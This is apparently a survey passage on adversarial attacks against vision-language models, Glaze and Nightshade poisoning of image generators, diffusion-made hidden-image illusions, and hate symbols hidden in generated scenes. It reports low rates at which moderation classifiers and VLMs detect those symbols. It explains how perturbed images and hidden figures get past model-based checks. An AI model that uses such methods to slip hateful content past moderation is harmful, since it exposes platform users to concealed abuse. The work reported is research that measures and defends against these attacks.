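Because many altered images work through a CLIP-type encoder, models that learn from pictures and text together might be harder to fool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *FusionAudit*, dividing 18 open VLMs into three groups. The oldest group, which includes LLaVA-1.5, connects a ready-made encoder to a language model. The middle group had large-scale joint training, but the picture enters the language model only at the start. In the newest group, information from the picture enters at several layers, or pictures and text share layers from the beginning.

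The researchers asked 1,500 questions about charts, documents and other pictures, and counted only those that a model had answered correctly before any change. They had full access to the models' weights and changed pixels by up to 8 brightness steps. Attacks on the encoder's output caused errors on an average of 45.2% of these questions for the oldest group of models, 40.7% for the middle group and 16.5% for the newest.

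The newest models were less resistant when the researchers targeted the answer itself. They used the whole model to compute a change to the image that would favor a wrong answer at the first point where the wrong and right answers differ. This succeeded on 88.8%, 73.7% and 56.8% of the questions in the three groups. Closely integrating pictures and text seems to make attacks on the encoder less effective without removing the models' vulnerability to altered images.

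In a follow-up test, the researchers took errors caused by another attack on the whole model and reset the language model's internal signals to their values for the original picture, starting from the first layer. This recovered the right answer in 92.2% of cases in the oldest group and 25.6% in the newest, where information from the altered picture could enter again at later layers.

The averages also hide a large difference between model families. In the newest group, the attack on the encoder succeeded on 9 to 12% of questions with the six Qwen models, but on 50.1% with Gemma-4-E4B, the only other model. The two Gemma 3 models in the middle group had rates of 38.1% and 45.2%, so closer integration brought no visible gain in that family. Qwen improved somewhat, since the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models had rates of 13 to 19%. *FusionAudit* cautions that the groups also differ in training data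 and scale. On these figures, a model's family predicts the attack's success at least as well as the way it combines pictures with text.

The researchers also pasted a written wrong answer onto each picture. Models in the middle group could read it 68.6% of the time when asked to, but repeated it as their answer only 15.9% of the time. In the newest group, the figures were 81.0% and 11.6%. The models that read better were therefore no easier to mislead with an obvious label.

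Text misled the models more often when it looked like part of the picture. An image editor added the wrong answer as, for example, a note on a chart or lettering in the scene. This caused errors on 34.5% of questions in the middle group and 28.2% in the newest, compared with 20.9% and 13.2% for the pasted labels. To check that the editor had not damaged the original evidence, the researchers covered the added text in 100 pictures that had misled one model. The model then answered correctly on 98 of them.

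These findings do not fully settle whether training a model on pictures and text from the start makes it safer. The researchers found no open model that met their strictest definition, which requires a single network for both pictures and text with no separate vision part. The 18 models also did not include Gemma-4-12B, which has no encoder.

### Protecting artworks with the same method

Artists can use changes in embedding space to protect their work. A person who wants to imitate an artist can give an image generator some of that artist's pictures as extra training. Glaze, a program that Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced in *Glaze* (2023), alters pictures before the artist publishes them, so that a generator learns a different style. It first makes a copy of the artwork in another style, then looks for a faint change δ that brings the original close to that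 copy in the generator's internal representation:

minimize over δ: ‖ Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_restyled) ‖², with a limit on how visible the change may be

Here Φ is the generator's image encoder. The objective is nearly the same as for a false label, except that the target is a restyled picture instead of a text. People still see the artist's own style, but a generator trained on the altered pictures learns a style closer to that of the restyled picture.

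The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 artists about AI art and Glaze, and had artists judge imitations made by generators trained on Glaze-protected work. They reported that Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions, and more than 85% of the time when they tried countermeasures against it.

Nightshade, a second tool from the same group, changes the object a generator learns rather than the style. A picture that people see as a dog, and that is captioned as one, might be represented inside the model as a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. *Nightshade* (2023) reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to a particular request, and that the damage spread to related subjects. So few can be enough because even an enormous training collection may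 contain relatively few pictures of any one subject.

Critics object that such tools can give artists a false sense of security. An artist cannot know which generator an imitator will use, so the protection works only if it transfers to that generator. The artist also cannot alter copies that other people have already downloaded, and an imitator can keep those copies until better methods appear. Later research has weakened the tools' protection. The developers have acknowledged that Glaze is not a permanent solution. They say Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed training data more expensive to use, so that paying artists for a license becomes a reasonable alternative.

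## 2022 to 2024: image generators that hide one picture in another

Image generators made it easy to produce pictures with a hidden second figure that people can find but models often miss. Perturbed images are the opposite, since they mislead a model through changes that people can hardly see. The best-known pictures with hidden figures come from Stable Diffusion, which became publicly available in 2022.

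### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from pictures. If x₀ is a training picture and ε is random noise of the same size, the noisy version at step t is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The number α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. At α_t = 0.99, the mixture keeps 99.5% of the picture's contrast and adds 10% of the noise, and at α_t = 0.01 the two percentages are swapped.

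The network receives x_t, the step t and a text description y, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimize the squared error of that prediction:

‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, y, t) ‖²

To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backward. In one common version, each step uses the predicted noise ε̂ to estimate the finished picture, then mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before:

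x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂ ) / √α_t

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂

The first estimates are vague because almost any picture could lie under heavy noise. Large shapes settle before fine detail because they have much more contrast in ordinary pictures, so they show through sooner as the noise decreases. Anything meant to shape the overall layout therefore has to act early.

The description alone usually affects the prediction too weakly. A technique called classifier-free guidance makes one prediction with the description and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

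ε̂ = ε_without + γ · ( ε_with − ε_without )

If the model predicts 0.2 for a pixel without the text and 0.3 with it, and γ is 2, the result is 0.4. A larger γ makes the picture fit the description more closely.

### Making a scene follow a layout

A text description is a poor way to specify where things should go. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave Stable Diffusion a second input, a picture of the desired layout, such as a sketch or a map of distances. Their ControlNet keeps the original network fixed and adds a copy of its encoder, the half that takes in the noisy picture. Only the added parts change during training. For a block F of the network, with weights Θ, input x and layout c, the output becomes

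y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F( x + Z₁(c); Θ_c ) )

The first term is the original block, and the second is the copy, whose weights Θ_c start equal to Θ. Z₁ and Z₂ are simple connecting layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the second term is zero and the system behaves exactly like Stable Diffusion.

A layer that outputs only zeros can still learn, because the correction to each weight depends on the layer's input, which is not zero. Z₂ changes first, and once its weights are no longer zero, corrections also reach the copy and Z₁. The layout's influence starts at zero and grows, so training never feeds random values into a network that already works. When Zhang and colleagues started the connecting layers with random weights instead, the results fell to about the level of a much simpler design with a single layer in place of each copied block.

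Training uses the same noise-prediction error as before, with the layout as an extra input. The researchers left out the text for half of the examples so that the network would learn to recognize what a layout could represent. The network at first produced good pictures that ignored the layout, then suddenly began to follow it, in one case at training step 6,133.

Twelve people ranked pictures that five methods had made from 20 sketches, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet averaged 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for fidelity to the sketch. However, the layout influences the scene without fully determining it. In another test, the researchers generated pictures from maps of labeled regions and used a program to recover the regions from the pictures. The average overlap with the original maps was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.58 for real photographs.

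Training a ControlNet also takes little computing power and data. A version for distance maps was trained in five days on one consumer graphics card, using 200,000 examples. When twelve people tried to tell its pictures from those of an industrial model trained on more than 12 million images, they were right only 52% of the time. These modest requirements help explain why small groups soon trained ControlNets for their own purposes.

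### From QR codes to spiral villages

One such purpose was making decorative QR codes. A scanner only has to distinguish the code's dark squares from its light ones, so a picture can serve as a code if its shadows and highlights follow the grid. Fu, 赛博迪克朗 and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion QR Code 101*, credit the idea to the people behind QRBTF, a QR code generator, and say it first appeared in a Reddit post by the user nhciao. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QRBTF*, say the generator was trained with ControlNet.

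On June 26, 2023, Monster Labs released its own ControlNet for QR codes, which became known as QR Monster. Know Your Meme dates the technology from that release, but the idea is probably slightly older, since Fu's June 30 blog post, *Refining AI Generated QR Code* (2023), mentions that he had written about making such codes the week before. Hyperallergic's *Inside the Magical World of AI Prompters on Reddit* gives the example of a restaurant that makes a picture of a pizza whose pepperoni slices form a code for the menu.

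The makers of these codes wanted to hide them from people while keeping them readable by machines. Other users soon supplied patterns that people were meant to see. On July 17, a Reddit user posted a tutorial with scenes that contained the words "New York". On September 10, a user named Ugleh posted "Spiral Town", a medieval village whose buildings and shadows form a spiral. According to Know Your Meme's *Spiral Town / AI Spiral Art*, the post received over 3,000 upvotes in five days. Ugleh had given QR Monster a spiral instead of a code and reported spending about ten minutes on the picture.

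A second village, arranged as a checkerboard, drew almost 7 million views on X, according to TechSpot's *Trippy AI-generated geometric villages attract plenty of praise*. The OBEY street appeared on September 18. The website Glif then offered a generator that could put any short word into a scene, so people could now make such pictures without understanding ControlNet.

Monster Labs had published its QR code ControlNet on Hugging Face. Apolinário Passos, a researcher at the company, told Motherboard that the tool could also blend other black-and-white patterns into a picture while keeping the scene coherent. The network was trained on codes but has apparently learned a more general rule about which areas should be light and which dark.

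The pictures caused some alarm about subliminal advertising. Passos found that view sensationalist, though he expected advertisers to use such pictures openly as visual puzzles. Whiddington compared the reaction to a 1950s panic, after which the US National Association of Broadcasters banned subliminal messages in 1958. Later research has generally found those fears exaggerated. One Reddit user used the technique against advertisers by working the logos of Nike, Bayer and Exxon into pictures of deforestation, sweatshops and oil spills.

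People who see the hidden figure may still not realize that the scene is invented. In December 2023, an Instagram user posted spiral-shaped views of Iran, captioned as reimagined cityscapes. An archaeology account shared one and got more than 110,000 likes, along with complaints from followers who wanted real history. Snopes confirmed that an image generator had made the pictures.

### Why the strength of control matters

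Users can set how strongly the layout affects the scene by multiplying the ControlNet's output by a number before it enters the original network. At zero, the generator draws an ordinary village, and at a high value it draws something close to the black-and-white pattern, with bits of village inside it. Hiding a figure in the scene requires a value in between.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the texture of a street scene makes pixels vary by about 0.3 around the local average. The control makes a letter-shaped area 0.2 darker than its surroundings. Up close, the texture masks this difference. If squinting averages 256 pixels that vary independently, the texture's variation shrinks to 0.3/√256, or about 0.02, while the letter is still 0.2 darker, so it stands out clearly.

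With weaker control, the letter might be only 0.02 darker, and squinting would not reveal it. With much stronger control, it might be 0.8 darker, which would make the word obvious at any distance but leave little of the brightness range for the street. In real pictures, neighboring pixels tend to vary together, so blurring removes less of the texture than in this example, and the letter has to be darker to show.

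Fu describes the same balance for QR codes. A picture that departs too far from the code will not scan, while one that stays too close looks like any other QR code. *Text2QR* (2024) reports that the ControlNet method was often unstable and needed extra control models and manual adjustment to produce codes that scanned and looked good.

The user study by Zhang and colleagues incidentally measured this trade-off for an older method that follows sketches. Stronger guidance from the sketch raised the method's average rank for fidelity from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered its rank for quality from 3.21 to 2.52.

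QR Monster works best with simple black-and-white patterns. *PTDiffusion* (2025) can hide an ordinary picture and needs no additional training. A Fourier transform splits a picture into frequencies, each with a strength and a phase, or position. The phases largely determine where edges and shapes lie. While the diffusion model reconstructs the picture to be hidden, PTDiffusion gradually transfers the phases of the model's internal signals to a second run, which generates the scene described in the text prompt. The resulting scene takes its structure from the hidden picture and its content from the prompt.

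### Adjusting a picture until every arrangement fits

Other methods take two or more descriptions instead of a pattern. *Diffusion Illusions* (Burgert, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from one or more physical pictures, called prime images, and a list of ways to arrange them. Each arrangement produces a derived image, which should match its own description. A picture might show a dog when upright and a sloth when turned upside down. In a harder version, four transparent sheets each show an ordinary subject, and stacking them over a light reveals a fifth.

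The method adjusts the prime images with a signal called score distillation. It adds random noise η to a derived image d, asks a diffusion model to predict that noise given the description y, and compares the two:

loss = | η − ε_θ(d + η, y, t) |

If the image fits the description, the model can separate the added noise from the picture fairly well. Otherwise, its noise prediction also includes parts of the picture that are out of place, and the difference between the predicted and added noise indicates how to change d. The method passes this correction back through the arrangement to the prime images, rotating it 180 degrees for an upside-down view, and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

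In a second phase, the diffusion model redraws each derived image to fit its description better. The method moves the prime images toward these temporary targets for a while, then replaces the targets with new ones. This phase adds less noise to the pictures than score distillation does.

For stacked sheets, the arrangement is multiplication, because each sheet lets through only a fraction of the light:

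d₅ = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

The fifth picture is easier to hide because stacking the sheets multiplies the fractions of light they let through. If each of the four sheets lets through 90% of the light at one point and 80% at another, the difference on any one sheet is slight, but the stack lets through 66% at the first point and 41% at the second.

When Burgert and colleagues adjusted the pixels directly, the method stored the hidden picture in very fine detail. This made the picture harder to notice on the separate sheets, but it appeared in the stack only if the sheets lined up to the pixel, which printed sheets never do. The researchers therefore had a small neural network compute the color at each point on a sheet from that point's coordinates. This gave smoother pictures that worked when printed on transparent film.

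### Averaging predictions from several views

Score distillation is slow, because it adjusts a picture over many rounds. Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, build the second reading into the ordinary denoising process. At each step, they transform the noisy picture by every view vᵢ, such as upright and upside down. The diffusion model predicts the noise in each version according to that view's description yᵢ. They then undo the transformations and average the predictions:

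ε̃ = (1/N) · Σᵢ vᵢ⁻¹( ε_θ( vᵢ(x_t), yᵢ, t ) )

An earlier program by Matthew Tancik switched between the views at each step. This worked especially poorly with more than two views, and Geng and colleagues suspect that alternating pulls the picture back and forth. With averaging, the model often uses one object in several views. In one picture with three views, the same spot is a teddy bear's nose, a rabbit's eye and a rock in a waterfall.

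Only some transformations work. The model has learned to remove noise in which every pixel value has a variance of 1 and is independent of the others. The transformed picture has to contain noise of exactly that kind, mixed with the picture in the usual proportion. A linear transformation, which multiplies the list of pixel values by a matrix A, preserves the proportion. It turns the noise ε into Aε, and the covariance of the new noise, which records each value's variance and how the values vary together, is

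E[ (Aε)(Aε)ᵀ ] = A · E[ εεᵀ ] · Aᵀ = AAᵀ

AAᵀ has to equal the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A matrix A that meets this condition is called orthogonal.

In a picture of two pixels whose noise values are independent and have a variance of 1, swapping the pixels preserves both properties, so the model receives the kind of noise it was trained on. Replacing both values with their average makes them identical and lowers the variance to 0.5. The model can then treat the altered noise as part of the picture.

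Any rearrangement of pixels is orthogonal, including flips, quarter turns and jigsaw puzzles with two solutions. Inverting the colors is also orthogonal if zero stands for medium gray. A 45-degree turn usually fails because the software has to average neighboring pixels to fill the tilted grid. Adjusting the white balance multiplies the values by a constant and changes their variance, which produced spots in the pictures.

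Geng and colleagues also tried transforming the image with a random orthogonal matrix of 16,384 rows and columns, which mixes all its values together. The method still produced an image that fitted one description before the transformation and another after it. Nobody could see the second picture by looking at the first, and only someone with the right matrix could recover it.

Stable Diffusion poses a further problem because it works on a compressed version of the picture, a smaller grid of codes that each describe a patch. Rotating the grid moves the patches without turning what is inside them, so straight lines come out as hatching. The researchers therefore used DeepFloyd IF, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.

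### One description for large shapes, another for fine detail

Blurring is not orthogonal, so Visual Anagrams cannot make hybrid images, the kind from 2006 that change with viewing distance. Geng, Park and Owens (2024), in *Factorized Diffusion*, solved this by leaving the noisy picture as it is and filtering only the predictions. The model makes one noise prediction for each description, ε_far for the subject to be seen from a distance and ε_near for the one to be seen up close. With a blur G as the low-pass filter, the combined prediction is

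ε̃ = G(ε_far) + [ ε_near − G(ε_near) ]

This is the 2006 recipe with a single filter, applied to noise predictions instead of finished pictures.

A strip of four pixels can illustrate one step, with −1 for black and 1 for white. The picture should look like a panda from far away and a mountain landscape up close. For simplicity, the blur replaces the left two pixels with their average, and the right two with theirs.

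| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy picture x_t | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Noise predicted for the panda | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Its coarse part | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Noise predicted for the mountains | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Its fine part | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Combined prediction | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
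| Next picture x_{t−1} | 0.03 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 |

The last row uses the two generation formulas given earlier, with α_t = 0.36 and α_{t−1} = 0.64. This step is much larger than a real model would take, but it makes the arithmetic simple. The formulas reduce to x_{t−1} = 1.333 x_t − 0.467 ε̃. For the first pixel, this gives 0.400 − 0.373, or about 0.03.

In the new picture, the left pair averages 0.41 and the right pair −0.06, the same averages that the panda prediction alone would have given. The differences within each pair match those that the mountain prediction alone would have given. Each description therefore changed only its own part. A real blur filters out high frequencies gradually, so both predictions contribute to the middle frequencies.

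The two subjects still affect each other because the model receives the whole noisy picture each time it makes a prediction. Once a dark blob appears for the panda's ear, the model can turn it into a shaded slope when predicting the mountain. In 2006, people had to find two photographs whose shapes happened to match and line them up by hand.

The strength of the blur works much like the strength of a ControlNet. A weaker blur gives more frequencies to the subject seen from a distance, which makes it more prominent. Geng and colleagues also divided pictures into three frequency bands to make hybrids with three subjects. Separating brightness from color gave pictures that change in dim light, such as a rabbit whose ears become plumes of lava. Other pictures change when motion blurs them.

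The method can also keep part of an existing picture and generate the rest. For the T-shirt of CVPR 2024, a computer vision conference, the researchers pasted the conference's name over a photograph of the Seattle skyline. They kept the combined image's low frequencies and had the model generate the detail as a watercolor of the city. People close to the shirt should notice the skyline, and people across the hall should read "CVPR". The researchers made this hidden-word image without ControlNet, but retouched a few flaws with other software.

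### How well the images work

All three projects used CLIP to score their pictures, and only Factorized Diffusion also reported a controlled comparison by people. The basic measure is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a view and its description.

Geng and colleagues scored each flip illusion in Visual Anagrams by its worse view, so that a clear upright picture could not make up for a poor upside-down one. On 450 pictures made from pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as a cat and a ship, the best 5% scored at least 0.327 with their method, 0.316 with Tancik's and 0.260 with Diffusion Illusions. On 500 pictures with subjects they chose themselves, the thresholds were 0.326, 0.309 and 0.283.

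A second measure, concealment, tests whether CLIP can match each view to its own description rather than the other view's. With two views, a score of 0.5 means that CLIP cannot distinguish them. In a comparison of design choices, averaging scored 0.567 and alternating scored 0.560. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a typical lead of less than 0.003 in similarity would be enough for 0.567. The best 5% of the averaged pictures reached 0.679. The method evidently produces some good illusions among many ambiguous ones, which agrees with the researchers' remark that it does not work consistently.

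Telling the model to avoid the other view's subject improved concealment, but each view then matched its own description less well. A cat and a dog share fur, four legs and a tail, so avoiding everything catlike also makes a dog harder to draw.

Burgert and colleagues used a similar measure for their stacked sheets. Their method beat a baseline, which generated each picture separately, on everything except variety. The baseline was probably weak, because separate pictures don't need a second reading and should be easier to make. The choice of subjects and styles affected the scores more than the choice among four versions of the method. In one failure, a stack meant to show a bottle looked more like a cow.

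Factorized Diffusion compared its images with eight hybrids from 2006. Average CLIP similarity rose from 0.261 to 0.271 for the distant subject and from 0.272 to 0.292 for the near one, but the new version scored higher on only four of the eight distant subjects and six of the eight near ones.

People showed a clearer preference for the new hybrids. Seventy-seven online workers compared each old hybrid with the new version and chose which showed each subject more clearly and which was higher quality. On one of these three questions, 74.0% to 93.5% chose the new picture, depending on the pair, and the new pictures also did better on the other two. But the questions named the subjects, and the researchers shrank the pictures before asking about the subject meant to be seen from a distance. The study therefore measures how clear the hidden subject is to people who know what to look for, not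 how often people would notice it.

### Grading illusions with a model

CLIP is a questionable tool for evaluating these pictures, because it may miss one of the readings. *Illusion3D* (Feng, Sanjay and colleagues, 2024), which extends score distillation to solid objects that look different from different angles, cites research showing that optical illusions can mislead CLIP. A vision-language model would be no more reliable, since Pu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 18.68% for models and 66.43% for people across 12 kinds of perceptual task.

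As a result, the CLIP score can be too low or too high. If people see a spiral but CLIP responds only to the village, the picture scores low although the illusion works. A failed illusion can also score high because CLIP responds to a faint pattern that people cannot see. This second error is a real possibility when a method adjusts pixels to get a particular output from a model, as perturbed images show.

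Grading with CLIP is especially circular for Diffusion Illusions, because the method makes its pictures with Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to represent descriptions. Any blind spot in how CLIP represents a description could affect both the pictures and their grades.

Geng and colleagues reduced the problem for hybrids by giving CLIP 20 versions of each picture, blurred by different amounts, and keeping the highest similarity score. Blurring makes it easier for CLIP to detect the subject meant to be seen from a distance. A high score means the subject is recoverable, but CLIP might still miss it in the original file.

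The same concern applies to using a model to select pictures for a test of hidden content. If the model rejects every picture in which it cannot find the figure, the test will contain mostly easy cases and will make other models look better than they are. Checking the pictures with people who have not been told the answer would avoid this.

### General-purpose generators in 2025 and 2026

Newer generators follow complicated descriptions much better than Stable Diffusion did in 2022. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) scores them separately on drawing everything a description lists and on working out what it implies. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 89.7 on the first and 82.7 on the second. Qwen-Image, an open diffusion model, scored 78.0 and 49.3.

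Image generators still often fail on harder descriptions. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), Nano Banana Pro scored 40.0 under lenient grading and 23.9 under strict, compared with 15.3 and 5.5 for the original Nano Banana. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 29.6 and 14.9. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the descriptions first, GPT-Image-2.5's scores rose to 48.9 and 33.0. Rewriting helped a lot with lettering but very little with spatial reasoning.

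These scores measure general ability, not success at hiding pictures. A hidden word requires accurate letters and a scene with objects arranged to form them, so the weak gain in spatial reasoning suggests that a better text description may not be enough. ControlNet and Factorized Diffusion avoid this problem by controlling the layout or the frequencies directly. Many current generators also accept a picture as input, which would let a user supply the layout, but scores for text descriptions don't measure how closely a generator would follow it.

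## 2023 to 2025: hidden hate symbols and content moderation

By late 2023, people were using image generators to hide hate symbols and slogans in ordinary-looking scenes. Platforms receive too many pictures for people to check each one, so removing such an image depends largely on software or a user noticing it first.

### How platforms check pictures

A platform can compare each upload with known harmful files and check it with a moderation classifier or a VLM. Users can report what these systems miss, and human reviewers decide some of the flagged and reported cases.

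The comparison relies on hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file. According to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, a cryptographic hash identifies exact copies, while a perceptual hash can also identify very similar pictures.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 gray cells and records a 1 for each cell brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others. Two pictures with hashes a and b match if the number of differing bits is within a limit T:

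Σᵢ | aᵢ − bᵢ | ≤ T, where i runs from 1 to 64

Resaving a picture at lower quality changes few of these bits, so a limit of 10 differing bits would still catch the copy. Unrelated pictures differ in about 32 bits on average. If all the bits were independent, only about one unrelated pair in 100 million would fall within that limit.

Hash matching cannot detect a newly generated image because its hash is not yet in any database. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity, creates a hash only after assessing an image as child sexual abuse, according to its *All-time hash data*. Technology companies share a similar database for terrorist and violent extremist content through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). A hate symbol alone might not meet that database's inclusion criteria, which a working group examined for GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. Once a reviewer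 has identified an image with hidden content, matching can find copies of it, but a generator can quickly put the same symbol into a new scene.

Platforms could instead store a hash of the plain symbol, since shrinking a picture also brings out the hidden figure. Suppose the symbol makes half of the 64 cells 0.2 darker than the rest, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so that each cell is 0.1 above or below the average. If the scene's own light and dark areas typically shift a cell by 0.2, about 31% of the cells fall on the wrong side of the average, and the hash differs from the plain symbol's in about 20 bits.

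That is closer than an unrelated picture but still outside the limit of 10. Raising the limit to 20 would catch roughly half of such images, but each database entry would then match about one in 500 unrelated pictures. In a database of 1,000 entries, a harmless upload would match two on average.

Moderation classifiers can classify new pictures, but only in the categories their developers chose. OpenAI's moderation guide lists hate as a text-only category, and a picture sent without text gets a hate score of 0. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. Neither service can label a swastika in a picture as hate, even if it is openly displayed, though either might flag it for another reason.

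A VLM can apply any rule that someone puts into words, but only if it notices the hidden figure.

People find the figure more easily, but they need a reason to look. Users who notice it may share the joke instead of reporting the picture. Reviewers mostly see pictures that software or users have flagged. For example, Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* advises platforms to consider how much they trust their hash matches when deciding how many matches people should check. These checks can correct false alarms but do not find pictures the software missed.

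### Reports of hidden hate images

*For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) on November 13, 2023, gave an early account of AI-generated hate memes on the message board 4chan. After the Hamas attack of October 7, some users made openly antisemitic pictures with image generators. Within weeks, they were encouraging one another to hide the message in the scene. Cauberghs found hidden portraits of Hitler, Nazi symbols, racist and antisemitic slogans, and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature.

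These figures often go unnoticed and work as an inside joke for people who know to look for them. Cauberghs also raised a problem for human reviewers, who have to distinguish deliberate figures from accidental ones seen through pareidolia, the tendency to see familiar shapes in random patterns. A reviewer who gets this wrong could remove a harmless photograph of clouds.

*Propaganda for Fun*, by the ADL, a US organization that monitors antisemitism and extremism, documents similar pictures on X, TikTok, Telegram and Gab. On X, a far-right commentator posted a picture of a crowd crossing water, arranged to form the Happy Merchant, and asked who was behind the "invasion" at the US border. A classifier that judged the picture and caption separately could miss the accusation against Jews, because the caption names nobody and the picture appears to show only migrants.

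Hidden images have also passed at least one company's checks offline. On April 20, 2024, Hitler's birthday, a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit. One showed a mountain range that apparently contained a generated image of Hitler. The company that sold the space apologized and called the messages "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters".

Cauberghs and ADL give examples but no estimate of how common these pictures are. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner (2024), in *From Memes to Mainstream*, found a tutorial for making AI-generated propaganda that users had posted at least 500 times on 4chan. The repeated posting shows a sustained effort to recruit people, but the tutorial covered AI images in general. They also tracked four sets of images onto larger platforms, including parody film posters and a fictional Lego set. These sets spread widely without hidden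 figures.

The most recent count, CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), also leaves open how common hidden symbols are. It analyzes 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026, which together had more than 30 million views. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, groups the posts by platform and theme, not by whether they contain a hidden figure. It also finds posts by searching for antisemitic keywords, so it would probably miss a hidden symbol with an innocent caption. Video platforms accounted for 79.2% of the posts, which suggests that still images are now a minority of this material.

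### The Hateful Illusion dataset

Qu and colleagues built a collection of hidden hate images to test moderation systems. They started with 25 slurs and hateful phrases and 45 pictures of hate symbols, then removed any that GPT-4o did not classify as hateful or sensitive. That left 23 slurs and phrases and 39 symbols, for a total of 62 messages. Using Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, they combined each message with 30 scene descriptions, such as a forest or a desert, to make 1,860 images.

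Three members of the research team then labeled the images in two rounds. In the first round, they looked at each original image and recorded whether they immediately saw a message from the list. The remaining images went to a second round, in which the labelers saw blurred and shrunken versions. The majority decided each case:

| | Hidden words | Hidden symbols | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible at once | 248 | 783 | 1,031 |
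| Visible after blurring or shrinking | 356 | 184 | 540 |
| Not recognizable | 86 | 203 | 289 |
| All images | 690 | 1,170 | 1,860 |

The Hateful Illusion dataset consists of the 1,571 images in the first two rows, 84.5% of the total. Agreement among the labelers was 0.783, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The labelers knew which messages might appear, so they probably noticed more than an unsuspecting reviewer would. The symbols were easier to see than the words, partly because the researchers gave them a stronger influence on the scene.

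Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker meant to block unacceptable images. Qu and colleagues switched it off to make the dataset. When they switched it back on, it blocked only 3.0% of the 1,860 images. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) reports that the checker looks mainly for sexual content and that it flagged only 40% of the images that people considered unsafe.

#### Moderation classifiers

The researchers tested six moderation classifiers, four of them commercial, on the 62 plain messages and the 1,571 images that hid them. If a classifier had no separate hate category, they generally counted any "unsafe" result as a detection. They also measured false alarms, using harmless pictures that contained hidden digits. The table gives the share of each kind of image that the classifiers flagged:

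| Classifier | Plain words | Plain symbols | Hidden words | Hidden symbols | Hidden digits (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Microsoft Image Moderation | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Microsoft Multimodal Moderation | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2% |
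| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 17% |

Q16, an open-source classifier for inappropriate images, had the highest detection rate by far. None of the others flagged more than 4% of the hidden words or symbols.

#### VLMs

The nine VLMs answered three versions of a yes-or-no question about whether the image contained hateful, offensive or inappropriate content. Two of the versions also told the model to look for hidden patterns. These are the averages over the three versions:

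| VLM | Plain words | Plain symbols | Hidden words | Hidden symbols | Hidden digits (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82.6% | 53.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1% | 59.0% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7% | 43.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 9% |
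| Qwen-VL | 73.9% | 82.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CogVLM | 34.8% | 79.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| CogVLM-2 | 39.1% | 17.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | not reported |

Most VLMs recognized plain hate messages better than the commercial classifiers did, but that advantage nearly disappeared once the messages were hidden. No VLM flagged more than 7.2% of the images in which labelers had seen the message immediately, or more than 0.8% of those in which they had needed the second round.

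In a further test, the instructions gave the models the steps a person might use to find a hidden figure. LLaVA-Next's detection rate rose to 10.2% for words and 9.0% for symbols, the highest of any VLM. GPT-4o's rate fell to 0.4% for both.

Qu and colleagues also asked open questions about what each image contained, because yes-or-no answers cannot show whether a model has read the message. GPT-4o did best, identifying 5.6% of the hidden words and 6.5% of the hidden symbols. For symbols, recognizing that the content was offensive also counted as correct. The researchers attribute the failures largely to the models' vision encoders, and they found that blurring the images first helped many models.

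### How far hiding explains the failures

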